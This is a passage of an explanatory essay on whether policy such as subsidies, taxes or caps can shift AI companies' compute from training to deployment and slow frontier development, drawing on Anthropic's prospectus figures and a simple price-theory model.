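# Can policy move AI investment from training to deployment, and how far can frontier development be held back?

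## Training, inference and the policies that might move money between them

Companies that make artificial-intelligence models spend heavily on compute, the computing power that specialised chips provide in large data centres. They use it for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model, such as the months of computation behind a chatbot. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions, such as a chatbot's reply to a question. It makes up most of deployment, which means making a model available to users and serving them.

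Governments can try to influence how much compute goes to training and how much to inference. Some people want them to, either to spread existing AI faster or to slow the frontier (the most capable models at a given time, and the work to surpass them). Shifting money from building models to running them might do both, but much of the difficulty in the subject comes from the possibility that it would spread AI faster without slowing the frontier.

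### From pretraining to inference

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Pretraining sets those numbers. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the token (a fragment of a word) that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes a forward pass, which computes the prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how much each weight contributed to the error. Omaar's *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* explains that pretraining gives a model its base capabilities and post-training sharpens them for specific tasks.

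Some post-training still uses a fixed set of good answers, which people supply and the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the scores determine how the weights change. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. If one round uses 100 mathematics problems and the model tries each 16 times, it makes 1,600 attempts, which engineers call rollouts, and each may run to thousands of tokens. In one common method, the program compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same problem, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less so. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the comparison yields nothing, though the company has still paid for the whole group. Each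 update changes the model slightly, so the next round needs fresh attempts.

These runs also involve a good deal of trial work. Researchers train small models to compare designs, generate and filter synthetic data, and repeat runs that went wrong. Failed runs alone can use a sizeable amount of chip time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a small project to build a Cantonese reasoning model, lists 1,697 hours of chip time for the main reinforcement-learning stage and another 775 for failed attempts at it.

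Inference runs the trained model without changing its weights. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt, which depends on how fast it can do arithmetic, and then produces the answer one token at a time, which depends more on how fast it can fetch data from memory.

### One pool of chips

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, so one chip can usually do both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Firms can also rent their chips to other firms. In May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, was training its Grok 5 model in one of its two Colossus data centres while renting capacity across both to Anthropic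 for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). *GATE* (2025), a model of the AI economy by economists at the research group Epoch AI, also treats compute as a single stock that can either train larger models or run more copies of existing ones.

Chips can't always be switched between training and inference, and the limits mostly affect moves from inference to training. Chips in a large training run must constantly share results, while chips answering different users' questions need no close link with one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this difference as a possible way to tell the two uses apart from outside. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) shows that second-hand Nvidia V100 chips can serve a large model well enough but are harder to train on. They exchange data at 300 gigabytes a second, against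 900 for the later H100, and one breakdown in a run of several weeks can force the operator to go back to an earlier saved copy. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host some developers' models on their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may have no contractual power to use that capacity for research.

A chip that can train models can nearly always serve them too, but plenty of serving capacity could not easily be used for training. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the researchers behind a proposal to stop making training-capable chips for perhaps ten years and make inference-only chips instead. This change would be unnecessary if today's data-centre chips were already divided into training and inference types.

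### Research compute and customer compute

Dividing AI investment into training and inference works badly, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The same software that serves customers generates the rollouts, which are the model's attempts at training tasks. In tests by Gholipour and colleagues, generating rollouts took 49% of the average training step's time, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Earlier measurements they collected range from roughly 70% to over 90%. These are shares of clock time, and chips often sit idle while the slowest attempt finishes, so the share of actual computation may differ. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70% of computing resources when answers may run to 16,000 tokens.

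Reinforcement learning can also use far more computing time than the other training stages. In the Cantonese project, it used 1,697 hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, imitation of examples and preference tuning combined. But the project started from an existing model, and its total excludes that model's original pretraining, so the ratio is a poor guide for a company that trains a model from scratch.

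Company staff also run inference. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. This inference all goes toward building the next model.

If a law used the everyday meanings of "training" and "inference", a tax on training would count only changes to the weights and miss half or more of the time that reinforcement learning takes. A subsidy for inference would also pay for training rollouts and research agents.

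It is better to divide compute by purpose. Research compute is all the computing power a company uses to make stronger models: training runs, experiments, data generation and the internal inference that supports them. Customer compute is what it uses to serve outside users. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, draw nearly the same line for a proposed system of public reports, and they count rollouts and internal coding agents as the company's own use. Some chips fall into neither category because they screen for misuse, do safety work that adds little to capability, or stand idle.

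Even the line between training and inference is not always clear. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, the same computation has served a user and improved a model. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) doubt that any classification can track what improves capabilities. They would rather count too much as research than too little, since companies under a limit will relabel whatever they can. That seems right for a regulator, but the rougher division into training and inference is good enough for describing where the money goes.

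### Tilt and suppression

A tilt is a change in the ratio of research compute to customer compute, whatever happens to the total. Suppression is policy meant to reduce the absolute amount or speed of frontier development. People often switch between the two meanings. A hypothetical company that starts out spending $6 billion a year on research compute and $4 billion on customer compute shows why they should be kept separate.

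| Case | Research | Customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6bn | $4bn | 60% |
| Tilt while research grows | $15bn | $15bn | 50% |
| Suppression without a tilt | $3bn | $2bn | 60% |
| Tilt and suppression together | $3bn | $7bn | 30% |

In the second row, the research share has fallen by ten percentage points while research spending has risen two and a half times. A minister could truthfully say that the industry had shifted towards serving customers in a year when it spent more than ever on frontier development. The reverse also happens. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of its compute used to serve them fell.

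Research compute still grows if total compute multiplies by more than the old research share divided by the new one. If the share falls from 60% to 50%, that ratio is 1.2, so research compute grows whenever the total grows by more than 20%. AI companies have grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025. At that pace, a company that started at 60% would have to cut its research share to 15% within a year to keep research compute level, and halving the share would offset about six months of growth.

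Whether the policy in the second row slowed research depends on what the company would have spent on research without it, which nobody can observe. If the company would have spent $18 billion, the policy reduced research spending by $3 billion, even though that spending grew. If it would have spent $12 billion, the policy sped up frontier development. This could happen if a subsidy enlarged the customer business and the profits paid for more experiments.

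The last row of the table is close to what people mean by pacing, which is deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while deployment continues.

### The instruments

Six kinds of policy come up repeatedly.

- A subsidy lowers the price of the favoured use, for instance by paying part of a small firm's bill for AI services, so that customers buy more and companies assign more chips to them.
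- A tax raises the cost of the disfavoured use. A levy on research compute would make every experiment dearer and should lead companies to run fewer.
- A spending cap sets a ceiling on research compute, either as an amount or as a share of everything the company uses.
- A threshold rule imposes legal duties once a model's training exceeds a set number of arithmetical operations (FLOP), and discourages larger runs through the cost of complying. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the figures of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the US AI Diffusion Framework, which Washington has since dropped.
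- An export control denies advanced chips to buyers in particular countries and so limits the total compute there.
- Public purchasing makes the state a large customer for AI services, which gives companies a reason to put more capacity into serving.

How a policy is written can matter more than its type. A company that doubled its data centres could double its research under a cap set as a share of its computing, but could not add any chips to research under a cap set as a fixed amount. Export controls do not distinguish between uses unless they target chips suited to one of them.

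### Who wants a tilt

Advocates of wider adoption think governments have favoured training too much over deployment. Omaar argues that American policy on data centres, energy and exports has concentrated on training and neglected the capacity to run models close to their users, for instance in Kenya, where local data centres cut delays and costs. Her argument does not require anyone to train less, so what the second row of the table describes would suit her.

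It would not suit those who want slower growth in capabilities. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* aims above all to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Among other measures, the group has suggested minimum shares of compute for customers, because companies need a profitable use for the chips they withdraw from research. Existing models could keep those chips busy for a long time if Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* is right that present capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth. Rodriguez (2026) explains to a lay audience in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as they do today.

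In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster, but only if automated AI research crosses a defined danger threshold. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

Concern for national competitiveness is one argument for shifting investment toward deployment. Omaar wants more inference capacity abroad partly so that foreign users choose American models over Chinese ones. The same concern makes many people wary of holding back frontier development, since a rival might not slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is overstated because Chinese companies draw much of their progress from following American ones.

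### Leakage and supply elasticity

Leakage is restricted activity that moves to another place, firm or method instead of stopping, as when smokers respond to a town's cigarette tax by buying in the next town. In AI, some buyers obtain controlled chips through third countries, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes stopping them as one purpose of that US policy. A limit on research compute would invite subtler leakage. AI Futures Project notes that a developer could pay an outside firm to generate training data or run its rollouts, so that the work appeared in the accounts as service to a customer. The developer could also stockpile generated data before the limit took effect.

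Supply elasticity measures how much the quantity supplied rises when the price rises. If the price of bread rises by 10% and bakers make 20% more loaves, the elasticity is 2. If the price of seafront houses rises by 10% and builders add 1% more, it is 0.1. Elasticity also depends on how long suppliers have to respond, because a baker can make more bread tomorrow but a builder may need years to add houses.

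In the short run, the supply of AI chips responds little to demand. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* calls the supply chain "highly inelastic", and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. When demand jumped in early 2026, the price of an hour on a chip rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's figures. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that some heavy users of Claude reached a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes. Over several years, supply can respond far more as new factories and power stations are built.

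The effect of a policy tilt toward deployment depends on how much chip supply responds to demand. If supply hardly grows, extra capacity for customers has to come from existing uses. It could come from research at the same company or from the rest of the market, since the five best-equipped frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If supply responds freely, a company can meet the new demand with new chips and leave its research unchanged.

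## How AI companies divide their compute

The most detailed figures on how a frontier developer divides its compute come from Anthropic. The company filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added unaudited third-quarter results a week later. The prospectus gives Anthropic's total computing cost and the cost of serving paying customers. Anthropic does not disclose how it splits its compute between training, research and serving, so outsiders can only work out limits on how much goes to each.

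### Anthropic's half-year accounts

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |

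Tom's Hardware estimated the last three rows from figures in the filing. The bottom row divides cost of revenue (the cost of serving paying customers) by the cost of all compute. This gives a maximum, because cost of revenue can include non-computing costs such as support staff and payment fees. If those made up a tenth of cost of revenue in the first half of 2025, the customer share would be 39% rather than 44%. The row above gives a minimum, because it subtracts all of the cost of revenue and the highest estimate for free use.

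These rows do not quite match the division between research and customer compute. Free users are also outside users, and including them raises the two ceilings to 49% and 34%. The remainder also includes some computing that does not make models stronger, such as staff using Claude for office work. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving outside users, probably mostly research.

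Paying customers' true share could have stayed level while the ceiling fell, but only if items other than computing made up about two-fifths of the cost of revenue in early 2025 and almost none of it a year later, which seems unlikely. Free use also makes little difference. Even if it cost nothing in 2025 and the full $640 million in 2026, the ceiling would still have dropped from 44% to 34%.

Fees to cloud companies are a more serious complication. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic counts the fees they keep as a sales and marketing cost, and these fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year. If some of that money pays for chips on which the cloud companies run Claude, the accounts record some customer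 compute as sales and marketing. Adding the whole $2.7 billion to both serving and total compute would bring the customer share back to 44%, which would mean it hadn't fallen. That assumption is extreme, because the fees also pay the cloud companies for finding and billing customers, but the share quite possibly fell by less than in the headline figures.

### Why the research share rose as sales grew

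Taken at face value, Anthropic's accounts show that the share of compute spending going to training, research and internal use rose even as deployment grew. Revenue grew 14 times, spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3 times, and spending on training, research and internal use grew about five times. Serving paying customers accounted for only about a fifth of the extra $6.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute, so commercial success did not by itself shift its spending towards deployment.

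There are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for policy. One is that serving became cheaper. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose sixfold, from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 a year later. If Anthropic needed fewer chips for each answer, it could serve far more people without giving customers a larger share of its compute. Such gains can be large. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5, a Claude model released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while preserving Anthropic's margins.

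This matters for anyone who wants AI to spread, because users benefit from the answers they receive, however many chips produced them. The amount of work Claude did for customers probably grew by much more than 2.3 times, even as customers' share of the chips fell.

Higher prices could produce the same sixfold rise with no improvement in efficiency. A company's average price can rise without any change to its price list if customers move to more expensive models. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. A general price increase looks less likely, at least after June, because Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Separating the effect of lower serving costs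 from that of higher average prices would require the number of tokens sold of each model, as well as revenue and cost figures.

A shortage of chips also helps to explain why serving costs grew slowly. Anthropic states in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. But the shortage does not explain why research received so many chips, because Anthropic could have moved some of them to serving customers and earned more straight away. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigns its shared pool of chips to wherever they are most productive. The split between research and serving was therefore largely Anthropic's choice, though some chips may have been hard to move.

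Anthropic had a commercial reason to choose research. The newsletter thezvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Using chips for research brings in no immediate revenue but helps protect future sales. Research chips may also be getting more productive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a warning in the amended filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of AI-driven acceleration in progress.

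Companies order capacity long before they use it. Anthropic chose the size of its early-2026 pool when its sales were a small fraction of what they became. This explains why its revenue grew faster than its total compute, but not how it divided the pool once the chips arrived. Timing could still have affected the split, since one large training run can raise the research share for several months, and two half-years are too few to show a trend.

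### How Anthropic handled the shortage

A company without enough chips to meet demand can limit its customers' use, raise prices, move chips from research to serving customers, or rent more chips at short notice. Anthropic limited how much heavy users could use Claude, and in the summer of 2026 it rented chips on a very large scale.

| Quarter | Compute cost | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
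|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $2.1bn | $1.4bn | $0.67 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.9bn | $2.0bn | $0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $3.4bn | $4.7bn | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $5.6bn | $11.6bn | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $9.9bn | $17.0bn | $1.72 |

Some of these quarterly costs are differences between published totals. The 2025 total, $7.33 billion, is from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and most of the other totals are from Sacra's profile. Until mid-2026, revenue grew much faster than compute costs, as expected for a company using capacity it had ordered long before. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent more on compute than in the entire first half. According to the filing, $5.0 billion of that quarter's costs, about half of its compute spending, was for compute under short-term commitments.

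Short-term compute costs "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts, according to the filing that Rijo quotes. Shares of spending are therefore a poor guide to shares of chips. If short-term chips cost twice as much and took half of the spending, they would make up only a third of the chips. A company could then report a larger customer share of spending by assigning its expensive chips to customers in its accounts, without moving any chips out of research.

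Anthropic's decision to rent chips at a premium also gives a rough idea of how much it valued research. It could have served more customers at no extra rent by moving chips away from its researchers. Renting instead suggests that it valued keeping those chips in research at no less than the premium price. The inference is weaker because a long training run is hard to interrupt, and because Anthropic may also have moved some research chips to serving customers.

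The expensive chips seem to have paid, or nearly paid, for themselves. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, but $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme contributed to the loss. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that adjusted operating income, which excludes those charges and share-based pay, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The company expects to use even more short-term compute soon.

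Developers that order far more capacity in advance would avoid the premium but risk demand falling short. Anthropic has now signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast early in 2026 that if growth was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt", according to Hindustan Times. A developer that fears this will tend to order less than it might need and rent the rest.

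Renting eases one company's shortage without adding chips to the world's stock. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's rent to SpaceX, xAI's owner, will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Those chips are no longer available to train xAI's own models. Compute can therefore move from research at one company to serving customers at another, and an observer would have to look at both companies' research shares to detect the shift. Whether it happened here depends on what Anthropic does with the chips.

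### OpenAI and other developers

An older estimate for OpenAI gives a similar division. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion, a little under 30%, to inference for users. Most of the research money went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models, so a tax or rule that applied only to those final runs would have missed most of OpenAI's research compute.

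OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 are less helpful. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of compute for every purpose, so its total bill doesn't show how much compute went to research and how much to serving users. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which suggests that most of its serving ran on Microsoft's compute. Compute was also the largest cost at Anthropic that year, at 58% of operating expenses.

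The same method would work less well for some other developers. Google builds its Gemini models into Search and its office software, so part of the cost of serving them falls under much older businesses. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI publish their models' weights, so other companies can run the models on their own chips. Sacra notes that American providers, including Fireworks, offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 this way. Moonshot's accounts could show a very high research share even if people used its models heavily, because other companies would be paying for much of the inference.

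### Why inference can exceed training across the market

Estimates for the whole AI market often put inference above training. These estimates and the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other.

This is partly because frontier developers own or rent only some of the world's chips. Banks, shops and software companies also use AI compute, mostly to run models that somebody else trained. Suppose frontier developers hold 45% of all AI compute and use 30% of it for customers, while everyone else holds the other 55% and uses 80% of it for inference. Inference for users would then take about 58% of the total, even though every frontier developer uses most of its own compute for research.

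The rest of the explanation is that the market-wide figure and the company figure measure different things, because much research compute is also used for inference. A developer might use 30% of its compute for customers and 70% for research, with half of the research compute generating rollouts or running research agents. Inference would then take 65% of its compute, even though only 30% serves customers.

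A government that wanted more compute to go to inference than to training could therefore find that it already does, with no change in the compute going into stronger models. It would have to look at the research compute of a few companies to slow frontier development. If it wanted to spread AI, it might care more about the chips outside those companies, but Anthropic's prospectus has no information on those chips.

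### How a company would respond to policy

The accounts show how chips were divided under one set of prices, but not how that division would change if a government altered those prices. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers brought in nearly seven times what it cost, and customers wanted more, yet Anthropic kept most of its compute for other uses. This is consistent with either a large or a small response to a subsidy for serving, because the sevenfold return is an average over all sales and doesn't show what the next customer would have paid. If research was much more valuable to the company than serving more customers, a modest subsidy might make little difference. If the next customer would have paid much less than average, and the next research experiment was worth little more than serving that customer, a small subsidy could move many chips to serving.

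It is just as hard to tell whether deployment pays for research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had about 2% of its revenue, or roughly $23 million, left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Its other compute cost at least $1.2 billion, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later it had 66% left, or about $10.8 billion, and its other compute cost $5.9 billion, so revenue from customers could cover all of that compute and leave money for salaries and other costs.

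A policy that enlarges the customer business would not necessarily enlarge research. Anthropic ordered much of the capacity before most of this revenue arrived, and at the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, having raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding. It could probably have afforded the same research without the extra sales. Expected future sales may have mattered more than actual sales, since they helped persuade investors to supply the money. Better models could also have increased both sales and research spending, by attracting customers and giving the company reason to spend more on the next model.

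To separate these effects, an observer would need to know how many chip-hours went to each use before and after a price change that the company did not choose. Data from the summer of 2026 would not be enough, because Anthropic cut its own prices, released new models and rented extra chips within the same few months.

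## The effect of a subsidy or tax in price theory

Where company accounts don't show how a developer would divide its chips between training and inference under a subsidy or tax, price theory can predict it, given assumptions about how each use earns money. The prediction depends heavily on the elasticity of chip supply.

### Training as a fixed cost

A company pays for training once, however many people use the model. Suppose an extra $1 billion of training would improve a model enough to add two cents of profit to each task it does. The company would recover that money only if customers used the model for at least 50 billion tasks before a newer one replaced it. If the company expected 40 billion, it would skip the extra training. A subsidy that made AI cheaper and raised use to 60 billion tasks would make the extra training profitable.

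Companies can spread the cost of training over a very large number of uses. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a rule of thumb that a single inference takes about the square root of the number of operations used in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations would then need about 10^12 for one inference, so its owner could run it about a trillion times before inference had used as much compute as training. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, argue that this gives AI increasing returns, because someone with twice the compute can train a model that runs more efficiently and also run more copies of it, which more than doubles output.

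An inference subsidy therefore has two opposing effects on training. It makes serving customers a cheaper use of a chip than research, which shifts chips away from training. It also enlarges the market over which the company can spread the cost of training, which makes training more worthwhile. Economists call this second effect the market-size effect.

### A worked model

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are round assumptions rather than estimates. In it, "training" means all research compute and "inference" means all customer compute.

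In a simple model, identical laboratories, each too small to affect the price of chips, buy training compute T and inference compute I. Each earns A × T^a × I^b in revenue, where A is a constant, a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. Revenue rises by about 3% with 10% more training compute and by about 4% with 10% more inference compute, and each further unit of either adds less revenue than the last.

A laboratory that maximizes profit spends more on training until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of revenue. With this formula, that happens when training spending reaches 30% of revenue and, by the same reasoning, inference spending reaches 40%. A laboratory with revenue of $10 billion would spend $3 billion on training and $4 billion on inference, and keep $3 billion as profit.

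Now suppose the government pays a share s of the cost of inference and adds a tax t to the cost of training. If p is the price of a chip, the training bill becomes p(1 + t)T and the inference bill becomes p(1 − s)I. The two bills must still stand in the ratio of a to b, which gives:

T/I = (a/b) × (1 − s)/(1 + t)

The price of chips drops out of this equation, so the policy changes the ratio by the same amount whether chips are plentiful or scarce. But its effect on the amount of training does depend on how scarce chips are.

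| Policy | Training's share of chips | Unlimited chips at a fixed price | Fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | No change | No change |
| 20% inference subsidy | 37.5% | Training +35%, inference +68% | Training −12.5%, inference +9% |
| 20% training tax | 38.5% | Training −31%, inference −17% | Training −10%, inference +8% |
| Both | 33% | Training −6%, inference +40% | Training −22%, inference +17% |

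With unlimited chips, the subsidy leads the laboratory to buy more inference. Serving more customers makes a better model worth more, so the laboratory also trains more, and the better model makes further inference worthwhile. Spending stops growing when revenue has risen by about 35%, to $13.5 billion. The training bill is still 0.3 of revenue, so it also rises by 35%, to $4.0 billion. The laboratory's own inference bill rises to $5.4 billion. Because the laboratory pays 80 cents for each dollar of inference, this buys $6.7 billion of inference, 68% more than before.

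If the stock of chips is fixed, every chip moved to inference must come from training. The larger market still makes a better model more valuable, but it can't increase the number of chips available to train one.

The tax cuts training in both cases, so it is the safer of the two policies for a government that wants less frontier research. Customers lose if laboratories can respond by buying fewer chips, but gain if the chips that leave research can only be used to serve them. A government that also wants more deployment could use both policies. With unlimited chips, the tax would pay for half of the subsidy.

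### How chip supply changes the result

Real chip supply lies between the two extremes. If a 10% rise in chip prices increased supply by about 10%, the subsidy would cut training by 3%. If it increased supply by about 30%, training would rise by 7%. The subsidy leaves training unchanged when the supply elasticity is about 1.5. For a very small subsidy, that elasticity is 1/(a + b), or about 1.4.

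The same subsidy could therefore hold research back at first and speed it up later, once suppliers have had time to expand. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A government that judged its subsidy after one year might see research compute fall and expect the fall to continue, even though higher chip prices would already be giving suppliers a reason to build the capacity that would reverse it.

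The effect of a subsidy also depends on the size of the subsidised market. A small country can buy more chips from the rest of the world without raising their price much, so its laboratories could respond almost as if supply were unlimited. Some of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to laboratories elsewhere.

When the supply of chips is fixed, their owners capture nearly all of the subsidy. In the model, laboratories bid against one another for chips to serve customers and push the price up by 14%, so chip owners receive about 97% of the government's money. A laboratory that began with $10 billion of revenue receives a subsidy of about $1.0 billion but pays almost as much extra for its chips. Its profit falls slightly because the subsidy has moved chips away from their most profitable use.

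This might not happen immediately. A laboratory with a multi-year, fixed-price contract would keep the benefit until the contract ended, and a company such as Google would gain because it owns chips. A subsidy equal to a fifth of the cost of inference would give customers 9% more inference.

### How far the assumptions matter

The figures for unlimited chips depend heavily on the exponents. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the subsidy would raise training by 14% instead of 35%. With a fixed stock of chips, it would still cut training by 13%, almost the same as before. The fall in training when chips are scarce is therefore a much more robust result than the rise when they are unlimited. The model fails if the exponents add up to more than one, because a laboratory facing a fixed chip price would then grow without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu describe increasing returns in output, but revenue can still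 have diminishing returns if extra answers sell for less.

**Substitution.** In the formula, training and inference are complements, since more of one makes the other more valuable. They can also be substitutes, because a less thoroughly trained model may give equally good answers if it reasons for longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that roughly 25 times the inference can make up for cutting training to a tenth. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that companies able to make this trade freely should spend comparable amounts on each.

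At MIRI's rate of substitution between training and inference, the cheapest way to do a fixed amount of work at a fixed quality is to spend 1.4 times as much on training as on inference. A 20% inference subsidy would then cut training by about 9%, even with unlimited chips. Training would exceed its old level only if the number of tasks grew by more than 25%. Substitution probably matters less at the frontier, because MIRI finds that top performance needs large amounts of both.

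Some training wins customers from a rival without enlarging the market. Suppose two laboratories compete for a market with a fixed total profit before training costs, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined training. Each would spend a quarter of that profit on training. A subsidy that raised the profit by 20% would raise training by 20%, if chips were available at a fixed price. A 20% tax on training would cut training by 17% but leave both laboratories' profits unchanged, because neither would lose market share to the other.

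That makes a tax on all laboratories look attractive even to the companies paying it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the race between laboratories "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each has reason to continue even if all would do better by slowing down (Stanford GSB, 2026). But if only one of the two laboratories paid the tax, its market share would fall from 50% to about 45%, and its rival would train almost as much as before.

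Investors can fund research before sales can cover it, as Anthropic's accounts for early 2025 showed. If investors set a fixed research budget in dollars, an inference subsidy would not increase training when the supply of chips was unlimited. With a fixed stock of chips, the subsidy would cut training by about 12%, because it would raise the price of chips and the same budget would buy fewer.

However, a subsidy that investors expect to last could increase research before it increases use, while a one-year subsidy might expand the customer business without affecting research.

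**Relabelling.** The model assumes that the government can tell training from deployment, which is hard when so much research compute goes to inference. If half of a laboratory's research compute is inference and qualifies for the subsidy, the subsidy would raise training by 66% with unlimited chips, nearly twice as much as before. With a fixed stock of chips, it would cut training by 7% instead of 12.5%. A training tax that missed the same half would lose nearly half of its effect.

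A tax on final training runs would miss most of OpenAI's research compute, and could raise less money as that research grew. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, partly because OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5 sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*. Yet OpenAI's projected total spending on research compute rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025.

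Chips may also be harder to move than in the model. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's prospectus lists the risk that the company could end up with leased hardware poorly suited to its needs. If a subsidy therefore drew few chips out of research, it would cut training by less than 12.5%, and more of the money would go to the owners of chips that already served customers.

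### The direction of research

The worked model has only one kind of training, but researchers can aim for a more capable AI model or for one that does ordinary work cheaply. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out a theory of how profit steers such choices, with examples that include skilled and unskilled workers. If the number of graduates rises, more people can use a tool designed for graduates, so inventing it becomes more profitable. This is the market-size effect again. But more graduates also produce more of whatever graduates make, which lowers its price and makes the tool less profitable to invent. This price effect favours inventions for whatever is scarce.

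Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two products when their relative price changes. Here, the reward for an invention means the price of what it helps produce multiplied by the quantity. If the relative quantity of one product doubles and the elasticity is 2, its relative price falls by 29%, so the reward for improving it rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by 75% and the reward halves.

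Suppose a government subsidised inference only on models well below the frontier. If customers readily switched between those models and frontier ones, developers would have reason to direct more of their research towards the subsidised models. But customers might need the two together, for instance if a frontier model planned a job and smaller models carried out the steps. Cheaper small models would then make frontier models more valuable, so the subsidy would encourage the frontier research it was meant to discourage.

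In theory, a high chip price also raises the reward for finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips, so a subsidy that pushes up the price could steer some research towards efficiency. It is unclear whether this would slow frontier development, since a developer can use more efficient methods to train a stronger model.

### When a subsidy is worth its cost

An increase in use does not by itself justify a subsidy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants. The firms pay the developer to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own specialised data, and pay again each time a customer uses it. The government covers part of the computing cost of fine-tuning.

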